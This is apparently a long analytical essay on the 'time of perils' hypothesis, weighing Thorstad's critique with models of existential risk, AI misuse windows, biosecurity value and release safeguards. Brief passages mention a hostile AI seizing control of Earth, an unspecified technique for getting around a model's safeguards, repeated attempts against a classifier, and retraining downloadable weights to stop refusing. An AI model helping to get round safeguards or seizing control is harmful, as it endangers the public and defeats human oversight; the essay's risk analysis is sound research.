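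This is the strongest of Thorstad's objections to the model, and it still applies to the later version. The model's planner can be quite impatient, with a discount rate of 2% a year, but it must still weigh the costs and benefits for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse some of their results. Their best defence is that policy only has to become good eventually. In their simulation, catastrophe is certain if society ignores the danger forever. If society instead ignores it for an extra fifty years after the peak should have come and then switches to the best policy, its chance of lasting survival falls from 65% to about 60%.

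Wealth may not cause that switch if countries fear each other. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, argues that fear of being conquered can make a country spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich it is. Wealth gives a country more to lose from defeat as well as from catastrophe. The wealth argument therefore depends partly on the unity that Ord hopes for.

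### Settling other worlds

Sagan proposed settling other planets to escape the time of perils, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity has no other realistic prospect of surviving in the long term. Settlements would give good protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts existential risk from all natural causes at about one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six from all causes. Settlements might also help humanity survive climate change, but he puts that risk at one in a thousand. Eliminating both risks would leave more than 99% of the total.

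Settlements give much less protection against dangers that can spread between worlds. Suppose each of ten settlements has a 20% chance of destruction in a given century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten perish is about one in ten million. But if a quarter of each settlement's risk comes from causes that would destroy them all, the chance of losing every settlement is at least 5%, however many there are.

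Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could stop an AI system that had taken control of Earth, or that Mars would be out of reach for terrorists able to infect everyone on Earth. He accepts that people living many light years apart might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, since nothing travels faster than light. But he expects it to take many millennia for people to spread that far, which is far too long for a short time of perils. Some writers think that settling space would increase existential risk by creating new military conflicts.

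The best case for early space settlement is that it could protect some people from pandemics. People on Mars would live behind airlocks and constantly monitor their air and water. Ships would take months to arrive, so most outbreaks on Earth would become obvious before an infected passenger landed. A pathogen would be likely to reach the settlers only if it spread silently for a long time or someone carried it there on purpose. A settlement could also help survivors on Earth rebuild civilisation after a disaster, but only once it no longer needed supplies from Earth. Even then, it would offer little protection from a hostile AI.

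### Technologies that work together

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gives several reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap sensors, physical barriers and sterilisation would stop biological attacks. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the resulting nuclear winter, and local manufacturing would let economies recover without global supply chains. Settlements in space would protect against disasters confined to one place, and AI systems that share human goals would block those that don't. Advanced technology could also keep policies stable. For instance, AI systems could maintain a ban for billions of years on wars with weapons of mass destruction.

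Shulman's approach considers the arguments together. Space settlement does little about AI, and better sterilisation does nothing about asteroids, but each could remove risks that the other leaves. Thorstad's objection that no single trend reduces risk enough is therefore weaker against the whole list. But to reduce total risk a thousandfold, the developments on the list would together have to remove 99.9% of it. If they removed 99% and left untouched one danger that accounted for the other 1%, risk would fall only a hundredfold.

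Most of the list consists of defences against known dangers. Thorstad's point about future technology applies here, since a pathogen sensor is no use against a weapon that nobody has invented yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include new technological solutions among the ways progress can reduce existential risk, but this shows only that some inventions make us safer, not that they will outweigh the dangerous ones. One possible answer is that science has only a few major discoveries left that could threaten humanity, in which case the risk from making new ones must eventually end. Nobody knows whether this is true, and even if it is, humanity would still have to live safely with everything it had already discovered.

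Shulman's point about stable policies is more promising because it could apply to unknown dangers. He expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable condition, and to change much less after that. Suppose that each century has a 20% chance of existential catastrophe and a 10% chance that humanity becomes permanently safe. In the remaining 70% of cases, the next century has the same chances. One of the two outcomes then happens after 3.3 centuries on average, and humanity ends up safe one time in three. If the chance of becoming safe is instead 20% a century, humanity ends up safe half the time.

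This calculation shows that a high risk today is compatible with a good chance of lasting safety. Shulman thinks humanity is probably more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe condition. But the result depends entirely on whether a permanently safe condition exists and how easy it is to reach. Every institution has eventually changed or collapsed, so such a condition would have to be far more durable than any institution in history. A lasting condition also isn't always desirable, since extinction is permanent and a dictatorship might be too.

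### AI as the end of the perils

Many people who believe in the time of perils expect AI to end it. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but says the conceptual and empirical questions are too difficult to address in one paper. So even if all his other objections succeed, they show only that the hypothesis depends on AI.

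In separate work, Thorstad doubts that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves until they far exceed human ability. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, that the slowest step in research limits its overall pace, and that computing faces physical limits. But AI doesn't have to improve rapidly to end the time of perils. If engineers needed a century of steady progress to build AI that could detect every attempt to make a pandemic pathogen, the dangerous period would last longer but could still end. Thorstad's arguments are a stronger objection to the idea that one system will gain overwhelming power before anyone can respond.

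Without such a system, AI could still reduce risk by making the other routes easier. It could speed up vaccine research, help countries check that rivals are obeying a treaty, and produce enough wealth to make large sacrifices for safety affordable. But its owners would have to use it for these purposes, and the incentives Leigh describes would still favour making technology more powerful. AI is also one of the main reasons people think existential risk is high. Even if very capable AI would protect humanity, humanity must first take the step risk of creating it.

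A single authority with advanced AI could avoid some of these problems. It would have no rivals to fear and no other government to leave the work of reducing risk to, and it could stop dangerous research anywhere. It would therefore provide the unity that Ord wants without nations first having to become more virtuous. It might also last much longer than any human government, because AI systems don't have to age or retire and could keep enforcing the same rules.

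The same powers could also make a world authority a lasting catastrophe. Ord describes a "world in chains", which *AI acceleration* summarises as a global totalitarian regime that uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Suppose a world authority would prevent a 20% risk of extinction each century but had a 15% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Creating it would carry three-quarters as much existential risk as going a century without it.

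This danger would be smaller if the authority had narrower powers. AI systems that only enforce a treaty, as in Shulman's example, would be much less dangerous than an AI that governs the world. But a treaty written today can't name every dangerous technology of the next thousand years, so someone would need the power to extend it, and a would-be dictator could abuse that power. Letting people remove the authority makes it less likely to become a tyranny, but they might remove it when they need it most. An authority that nobody can remove could keep the risk of extinction low for millions of years, but it could also preserve its founders' mistakes for that long.

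## How deep and lasting must the fall in risk be for it to matter?

Lowering existential risk today has enormous long-run value only if the risk later falls very low, does so within a few centuries, and stays low. Thorstad makes a good case for this with his models, and his critics mostly dispute how confident we need to be that such a fall will happen. If other dangers stay high, closing the AI misuse window does little for the distant future, though it could still save many people alive now.

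### If the danger never ends

*High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model that Thorstad takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If a century counts only when humanity gets through it, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

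Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value and can expect *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* more, which together come to *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 0.2%, because a higher risk means there is more to remove but a proportionally shorter future to save. Even abolishing this century's risk would be worth only one century. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005 of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 0.2%.

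A century is still worth a lot. With ten billion people alive, it contains a trillion years of human life, so a policy worth 0.1*v* is worth 100 billion years of life. But many real projects would change the risk by much less than a tenth. A project that cut it by a trillionth would be worth about one year of life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. He disputes the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically high expected value, but he doesn't deny that reducing the risk is worthwhile.

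The result is similar if one policy lowers the risk in every future century. If the risk is 20% a century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of *v*, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. Growth in the value of later centuries makes more difference, but mainly when the risk is already low. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% a century and 49,950*v* when it is 0.2%.

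### A dangerous weekend and a dangerous year

The time-of-perils model keeps the risk at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then lowers it to a floor of *r*<sub>l</sub>. The safe future after the perils is worth *V*<sub>safe</sub> = *v*(1 − *r*<sub>l</sub>)/*r*<sub>l</sub>, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *V*<sub>safe</sub>

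The first term is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than *fv*, so any astronomical value must come from the second term. There, *fr* is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones, and *V*<sub>safe</sub> is what humanity gains if it survives them all. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a risk of 20% a century.

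| Risk per century after the perils | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

(Thorstad's text pairs the 160*v* with a floor of 0.1%, but his table and formula give 0.01%.)

If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, each tenfold drop in the risk that remains afterward makes the policy ten times as valuable. If it lasts fifty centuries, the remaining risk hardly matters, because humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

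Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die before it ends, whatever they do on the first day, so they would do better to spend the money enjoying the time they have.

The comparison also shows that a high risk doesn't always weaken the case for reducing it. For a given *N*, *r*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> is largest when *r* is 1/*N*. If the perils last two centuries, the second term is about eight times as large with a risk of 20% a century as with 2%. If they last fifty centuries, it is about 2,000 times smaller with the higher risk. Someone who expects one or two very dangerous centuries followed by lasting safety can therefore consistently treat the danger as a reason for urgency.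 This reasoning doesn't work if they expect the same danger to last thousands of years, at least when the aim is to protect the distant future.

### What closing the misuse window is worth

The floor in this model includes every existential risk, so the long-run value of closing the misuse window depends mostly on dangers unrelated to misuse. Suppose misuse creates a 0.1% annual chance of extinction for ten years, and a policy removes it. The policy raises humanity's chance of surviving the decade by about one percentage point. If the risk afterwards is 10% a century, the future is worth 9*v* and the policy is worth about 0.09*v*. If the risk afterwards is 0.1% a century, the policy is worth about 10*v*.

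The next table repeats the calculation for the annual extinction risks that Clancy derived from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Annual extinction risk removed for ten years | Later risk of 10% a century | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustration) | 0.09*v* | 1.0*v* | 10*v* | 100*v* |
| 0.023% (experts) | 0.02*v* | 0.2*v* | 2.3*v* | 23*v* |
| 0.00016% (superforecasters) | 0.0001*v* | 0.002*v* | 0.02*v* | 0.2*v* |

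The forecasts cover more than AI misuse, so the last two rows probably overstate what closing the window would achieve. Even so, switching from the experts' forecasts to the superforecasters' changes the answer more than a hundredfold change in the floor does. An argument about the long-run value of preventing misuse needs defensible estimates of both the risk and the floor.

Defences built during the window might also remove some danger permanently, which would lower the floor on risk. If misuse accounts for 0.03 percentage points of an existential risk of 0.20% a year, as in an earlier example, ending that part forever would lengthen humanity's expected future from 500 years to about 588. That is a large benefit by ordinary standards, but the remaining risk of 0.17% a year keeps it from being astronomical.

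### Biosecurity with other risks included

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to an estimate of the value of biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that humanity would keep a population of ten billion for a million years if it avoided extinction. One of their three methods for estimating the biological risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, less than the roughly $100 that Thorstad takes as a benchmark for the best global health charities.

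Thorstad objects that this ignores background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity first. He also thinks a programme today is unlikely to keep biological risk down for a million years, so he calculates its value assuming it lowers the risk only this century.

| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, programme works in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
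| Total risk of 20% a century, programme works only this century | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Total risk of 1% a century, programme works only this century | $1,800 to $5,000 |

These corrections are reasonable, but the size of the first one depends on the total risk staying at 20%. If the risk stays there for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, with the million-year limit still in place, a programme that works only this century costs about $35 to $99 per year of life, just inside the benchmark. Thorstad mostly sets the time-of-perils hypothesis aside in this paper, but whether his conclusion holds depends on it.

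The same is true of Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who calculated in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed that Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> more lives over a billion years. Thorstad replies that the reduction is worth this much only if it lowers the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than 20%. This is a good objection if the risk stays constant, but if the risk falls almost to zero after this century, a small reduction now lowers the cumulative risk by almost as much.

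A low floor may not be enough either, because the value of a safe future depends on how many people live in it. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. No more than 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even if nothing drove humanity extinct. At ten billion lives a century, the whole future would be worth two or three *v*, and cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth at most about 0.06*v*. Birth rate projections over many centuries are very uncertain, though, and Thorstad invites readers to allow for that.

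Thorstad also considers a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity begins to settle the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the long-run extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad adds the assumption that each colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, the threshold drops to about 0.15%. How low the risk must fall therefore depends on what people expect humanity to do if it survives.

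### A slow fall, or one that doesn't last

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, which Muñoz Morán wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tries alternatives to Thorstad's sudden drop in risk. He measures value in years of the world as it is now, and considers an action that lowers extinction risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years. If each year has the same value, the action is worth about four hours when risk is constant and about three days when a time of perils ends in a sudden drop. Adding a second dangerous period later reduces the three days by only about 18%. But if risk declines gradually along the curve he chose, the action is worth less than five hours, hardly more than with constant risk.

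Muñoz Morán warns against relying on specific numbers from the model, and the result for a gradual decline depends on its speed. A simpler calculation shows that even a fall towards zero can come too slowly to matter. Suppose the risk starts at an annual rate equivalent to 20% a century and falls steadily towards zero. If it halves every century, humanity has about a 72% chance of surviving forever. If it halves every thousand years, the chance is about 4%, and if it halves every three thousand years, about one in 16,000.

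His time of perils ends with a risk of 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, which is the highest floor in Thorstad's table. A lower floor would make an abrupt drop look even better. Growth in value would matter more. If value grows with the cube of time, the same action in the same time of perils is worth about six million times as much.

The fall must also last. In the most favourable case in Thorstad's table, two dangerous centuries are followed by a floor of 0.01%, and the 10% cut is worth 160*v*. If each safe century also carries a 1% chance that humanity returns permanently to a risk of 20% a century, the value of the cut drops to about 1.7*v*, hardly more than it would be with a steady floor of 1%. If each relapse lasts only two centuries and safety then returns, the cut is worth about 4.4*v*, so even rare and temporary relapses remove most of its value.

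Thorstad describes keeping risk low as a coordination problem between generations. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, a single century with a one in ten risk adds as much risk as 100,000 centuries at the target level. Each generation bears only a small part of the harm from extinction, and none can punish a later one for carelessness. A lasting world authority might solve this problem, but it could also become a permanent tyranny.

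### Dangers that humanity faces only once

Some critics think risk per century is a misleading unit. The blog post *Extinction risk and longtermism* starts from the 0.1% annual extinction risk that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used to discount the future. If that risk stayed constant for 10,000 years, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving. The post argues that this is much too low, partly because some of the largest dangers, such as the creation of superhuman AI, may be step risks, which come from a single transition and end once it is complete. It may also be impossible to build such a system, in which case the risk never existed.

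Suppose the only danger is the creation of superhuman AI, which has a 20% chance of causing extinction. In each century, there is a 50% chance that someone creates it if nobody has already. The risk in the first century is therefore 10%. If that risk stayed the same in every later century, humanity would have a 65% chance of going extinct within a thousand years. In this example, the actual chance is just under 20%, and it never exceeds 20% over any longer period.

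This is a good reason not to extend this century's risk into the distant future without asking where it comes from. But the argument supports the time-of-perils hypothesis rather than making it unnecessary. If each century brings a new dangerous technology with a similar step risk, the constant-risk model is still right. Nuclear weapons suggest another difficulty, because humanity survived their invention but has lived with the danger of their use ever since. Misuse also looks mostly like a state risk, so the argument gives more reason to expect risk to fall to a low level and stay there for AI that escapes human control than for AI used by terrorists.

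### Whether a small chance is enough

Even a small chance that the risk will fall can make reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% a century forever, and gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in Thorstad's table. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.99 × 0.1*v* + 0.01 × 160*v*, or about 1.7*v*, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the 1% case. If the risk in that case falls to one in a million per century instead of one in ten thousand, the total rises to about 160*v*.

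The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes this the main reply to Thorstad's later paper. If there is a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it if we prevented a particular catastrophe, then preventing the catastrophe is only 100 times less valuable than if safety were certain to follow. Compared with estimates of up to 10<sup>52</sup> future people, a factor of 100 hardly matters. The same reply applies to falling birth rates, since even a 1% chance of an enormous population leaves a hundredth of the value.

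Thorstad has accepted part of this in discussion with readers. He agrees that, on many assumptions, even a one in a million chance that the time of perils is short and followed by very low risk would give existential risk reduction astronomical value. But he sees his argument as one of several that together might defeat longtermism, the view that the best actions today are those that most benefit the far future. Suppose the best work for the far future initially looks 10<sup>15</sup> times as good as the best work for people today. Someone who gives the time of perils a one in 100,000 chance has to take five zeroes off that number. Doubts about the moral theory remove another, and the chance that the future will be bad may remove one more. Thorstad calls this "shedding zeroes", and suggests that uncertainty about the time of perils might remove between three and ten.

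Taking ten zeroes off 10<sup>15</sup> still leaves a factor of 100,000, so this answer works only if the other doubts are also large or the initial estimate was lower. The answer also depends on whether one in 100,000 is a reasonable probability. Thorstad argues that, without a specific argument for it, the hypothesis should get a probability below one in a million, because few quantities in nature rise, drop almost to zero and stay there forever. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 to 10%. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement.

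In a report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard shows how someone might arrive at a much lower figure. He lists 18 premises behind the popular version of the argument, in which AI ends the time of perils and opens up a vast, valuable future. Among them are the claims that AI systems will be able to remove all other existential risks, that they will keep sharing human goals indefinitely, that nobody will misuse them catastrophically, and that there are no dangers we haven't thought of. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the argument would have a 0.00038% chance of succeeding. If each had a 75% chance, the argument's chance would be 0.56%.

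Bernard rightly offers these figures only as an illustration. Some premises may not be necessary, and many are related, since an AI able to prevent every pandemic could probably also stop a hostile AI. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be 15% even if they were independent. Still, the list is a useful check for anyone who finds the whole story plausible because each step sounds likely. Bernard concludes that a low probability is reasonable, and that people who rely on this argument alone must be comfortable acting on chances below 1%.

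Many people aren't comfortable with that, and there is a mathematical reason not to be. Suppose someone thinks that every floor between 0 and 1% a century is equally likely. The value of the safe future is finite for any particular floor above zero, but the average across all of them is infinite, because floors close to zero contribute without limit. The answer then depends on whether the floor is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and nobody has any evidence about that. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that any chance of infinite value outweighs everything finite. As a reader of the post objected, every alternative action also has some chance of leading to infinite value, so the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

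A 5% chance is different, since people often act on chances of that size. Suppose that, if humanity survives this century, it has a 5% chance of reaching a safe future worth 10,000 centuries like this one. Removing a 0.1% annual extinction risk from misuse for ten years would then be worth about 5*v*. The benefit would be about 1.1*v* with the experts' estimate of the extinction risk and about 0.008*v* with the superforecasters'. These benefits are large, but they would be astronomical only if the safe future were far longer or more populous than assumed here.

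Bentham's Bulldog also replies that preventing extinction today could have enormous value even if risk never settles at a low level. Even if a spacefaring civilisation always destroyed itself within 10,000 years, it might first create vast numbers of happy digital minds. But this argument depends on whether digital minds can be conscious, whether anyone would create so many of them and whether their lives would be good, which may be even harder to assess than the future level of risk.

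### People who are alive now

Preventing a catastrophe can be worthwhile even without a long future. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts the benefits to people alive today, justifies governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now. On this approach, a high background risk makes little difference. An existential risk of 20% a century takes only about 4% off the expected remaining life of someone who would otherwise live another forty years, and a higher risk from misuse means there are more deaths to prevent.

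In Righetti's model of lone biological attackers, substantial help from AI raises expected deaths by 12,000 a year, to 14,000. Over a ten-year misuse window, that is 120,000 extra deaths. Thorstad notes that many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 a year and forty years of life lost per victim, preventing all of those deaths would be worth $240 billion. A country with 4% of the world's people that counted only its own citizens would spend at most about $10 billion.

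Charities face a harder test because they have cheaper ways to save lives. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2021 that bed nets can prevent a death from malaria for about $5,000. At that price, $600 million would save as many lives as removing all the extra danger in Righetti's model. A programme to prevent misuse could be an excellent use of public money and still do less good per dollar than bed nets. Rethink Priorities suggests that work on existential risk may be about as cost-effective as work on global health or farm animals, counting only the benefits over the next few generations.

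Extinction could dominate this calculation even if we count only people alive today. The tournament experts' extinction risk of 0.023% a year amounts to about 1.8 million expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion, far more than Righetti's 14,000. The superforecasters' figure amounts to about 13,000. Anyone who trusts the experts therefore has strong reason to focus on the worst attacks for the sake of people alive today, while those who trust the superforecasters should worry at least as much about attacks that humanity would survive.

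Thorstad accepts that this kind of case can succeed. In *High risk, low reward*, he grants that some ways of reducing existential risk may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people alive today justify them, and he says the paper's arguments do little to challenge these. He also has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

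Which defences are worth funding also depends on which people we count. A sealed refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through the worst imaginable pandemic might be very valuable to someone who expects a long, safe future, but it would do almost nothing for the other eight billion people alive today. A vaccine that arrived early enough to cut an epidemic's deaths from a million to 100,000 would save 900,000 people, even if the epidemic never threatened humanity's survival.

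## Is it better to lower the risk, shorten the window or postpone it?

On current forecasts, lowering the risk would help most, provided the safeguards still work once people can download equally dangerous models. Shortening the window could help as much, but only if defences arrive years sooner. Postponing the danger helps only if defenders use the extra time.

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey estimated the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 1.25% if AI gives novices substantial help, and 0.4% if strong safeguards are also in place. The table applies these figures to a ten-year misuse window.

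| Policy | Annual hazard and length | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.25% for ten years | 11.8% |
| Lower the hazard | 0.4% for ten years | 3.9% |
| Halve the length | 1.25% for five years | 6.1% |
| Do both | 0.4% for five years | 2.0% |
| Postpone the start and the end by two years | 1.25% for ten years | 11.8% |
| Postpone only the start by two years | 1.25% for eight years | 9.6% |

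Halving the annual hazard has almost the same effect as halving the length of the window, because *H*, the sum of the annual hazards, is the annual hazard multiplied by the length. The safeguards do better here because the experts expected them to remove two-thirds of the hazard. To match that through speed alone, defenders would have to close the window in a little over three years. The table also slightly overstates the benefit of speed, because some risk remains after the window closes. With five years at 1.25% followed by five at the experts' baseline of 0.3%, the risk over the decade is 7.5%.

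The value of postponing the window depends on what ends it. If governments build defences only after attacks become possible, a delay moves the whole window and leaves the total risk unchanged. If the defences will be ready on a fixed date, each year of delay shortens the window by a year.

### Safeguards and downloadable models

Anthropic's recent releases show how companies try to lower the hazard. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model, which Anthropic launched on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, but a weaker model answered questions on some sensitive topics. These safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and they sometimes blocked harmless requests. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards removed and went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies.

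Within days, Anthropic suspended both versions to comply with a government order that cited national security, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government issued the order because of a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. Both versions were back by 1 July, and a new classifier that screens for misuse blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

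A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts using one technique may reduce misuse by less than 99%, because people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can reduce that chance by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but attackers can look for other techniques.

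Anthropic has since decided to pause the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers. Amodei (2026) announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as one of several measures to slow development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers fell short of the standard "that we believe more capable models require". The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further.

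Anthropic's pause keeps new dangers from reaching the public but doesn't reduce the existing ones. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models, including two released on 9 November, remain available. Rivals have also kept updating theirs. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but its effect on the total hazard will be small unless other companies do the same.

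Downloadable models are a more serious limit. A company can run a classifier only on computers it controls. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without the classifier and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Clancy doubts that anyone can keep people from obtaining open models that lack strong safeguards. The survey's 0.4% figure applies only if, among other conditions, the leading models stay proprietary.

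Suppose the safeguards hold the hazard at 0.4% for one year, after which an equally capable downloadable model appears and the hazard returns to 1.25% for the other nine. The total risk is then 11.1%, hardly better than the 11.8% without safeguards. It falls to 9.5% if the safeguards work for three years and to 8.0% if they work for five. Holding back a release therefore does little unless society builds other defences in the meantime.

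Screening DNA orders doesn't have this weakness, but it does nothing about cyberattacks. It also works only if nearly all suppliers take part, because attackers can buy from any supplier that doesn't screen.

People have long argued that controls of this kind can't last. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He thought attempts to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years. Clancy points out that several years could still be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. A five-year delay could cover half of a ten-year window.

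### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's attempt to shorten the cyber part of the window. Since April 2026, it has given selected organisations a preview of Mythos so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. About 150 organisations had received the preview by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Mythos 5 then replaced the preview, and Anthropic said it would offer the new model more widely through a trusted access programme.

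So far, finding flaws has gone much better than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic knew of fixes for only 6% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects, though many developers had had just a few weeks to respond. Attackers this autumn also relied mostly on familiar weaknesses, which organisations could have fixed without Mythos. Finding new flaws early doesn't help organisations, such as hospitals, that are a year behind on updates.

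Even a successful head start has to shorten the window by years to make a large difference. If it closed the ten-year window six months early, the total risk would fall from 11.8% to 11.3%. A head start could help more in cybersecurity, because software fixes spread much faster than vaccines.

Selective access also has drawbacks. The company that grants access and any government able to stop it decide who gets protection first. When Anthropic suspended both models in June, defenders lost Mythos 5 at the same time as the public lost Fable 5. Each organisation that can use a model with fewer safeguards is also another place where someone could misuse it.

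### Racing to safety

A more ambitious way to shorten the window is to speed up scientific progress. If the same science creates both the danger and the remedy, faster progress makes the danger start and end earlier. Clancy calls this racing to safety, and relates it to Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth may sooner make society rich enough to pay for protection.

Faster science lowers the total risk only if the speed-up continues during the dangerous period. If science advances 25% faster throughout, a ten-year window shrinks to eight years and the total risk falls from 11.8% to 9.6%. A single burst of progress beforehand would bring the window forward without changing the risk. If the burst brought the start forward by two years but not the end, the window would last twelve years and the risk would rise to 14.0%.

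The 2022 tournament's forecasts give some support to the idea that science could end the danger. Clancy adjusted them to exclude futures in which AI transforms the economy or something other than a pathogen causes extinction. The experts' estimate of the annual risk of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity still fell, from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% later in the century. The superforecasters' estimate fell only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Neither group said how much of the decline it expected from better science, so the forecasts are weak evidence that speeding up science would shorten the window.

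Speeding up science doesn't shorten the perils if something other than science ends them. In Clancy's main model, they end only when the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, for example because of transformative AI. The chance of this is 2% each year, so the perils last about fifty years on average. A programme that speeds up science by one year starts the perils a year earlier without ending them sooner, which adds about 2% to the total time in danger. To avoid increasing the risk of extinction, it would also have to make each dangerous year about 2% safer. Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%.

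Another problem is how long the benefits take to arrive. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person. An engineered virus could spread between countries in weeks or months. Software defences can spread much faster than Clancy assumes, so racing is a better strategy against hacking than against pandemics.

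### What a year's delay would cost

Clancy also calculates how dangerous science would have to be for delaying it to be worthwhile. He starts with a parent whose child will be born just as the perils begin. Let *d* be the added chance of dying in each dangerous year, and let *U* be the value of a whole life. The parent can pause science for a year, which delays the perils by a year.

Without the pause, the child faces one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*dU*. But the extra year of science also makes the grandchild's life better, by a fraction *x* through higher income and a fraction *y* through better health. The gain is (*x* + *y*)*U*, and the two are equal when

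*d* = (*x* + *y*)/2

Clancy puts *x* at 0.125% and *y* at 0.261%, which gives a break-even of about 0.2% a year. His full models, which cover everyone alive now and in the future, give 0.15% with a simple treatment of health and 0.13% with a more realistic one.

These figures are each person's added chance of dying, not the chance of an epidemic. A 2% chance each year of a pandemic that killed 1% of humanity would add only 0.02%. Such a pandemic would have to happen every six or seven years to add 0.15%. Clancy derives an added risk of 0.0385% from the experts' forecasts and 0.0021% from the superforecasters', so on mortality alone neither group's forecasts justify a delay.

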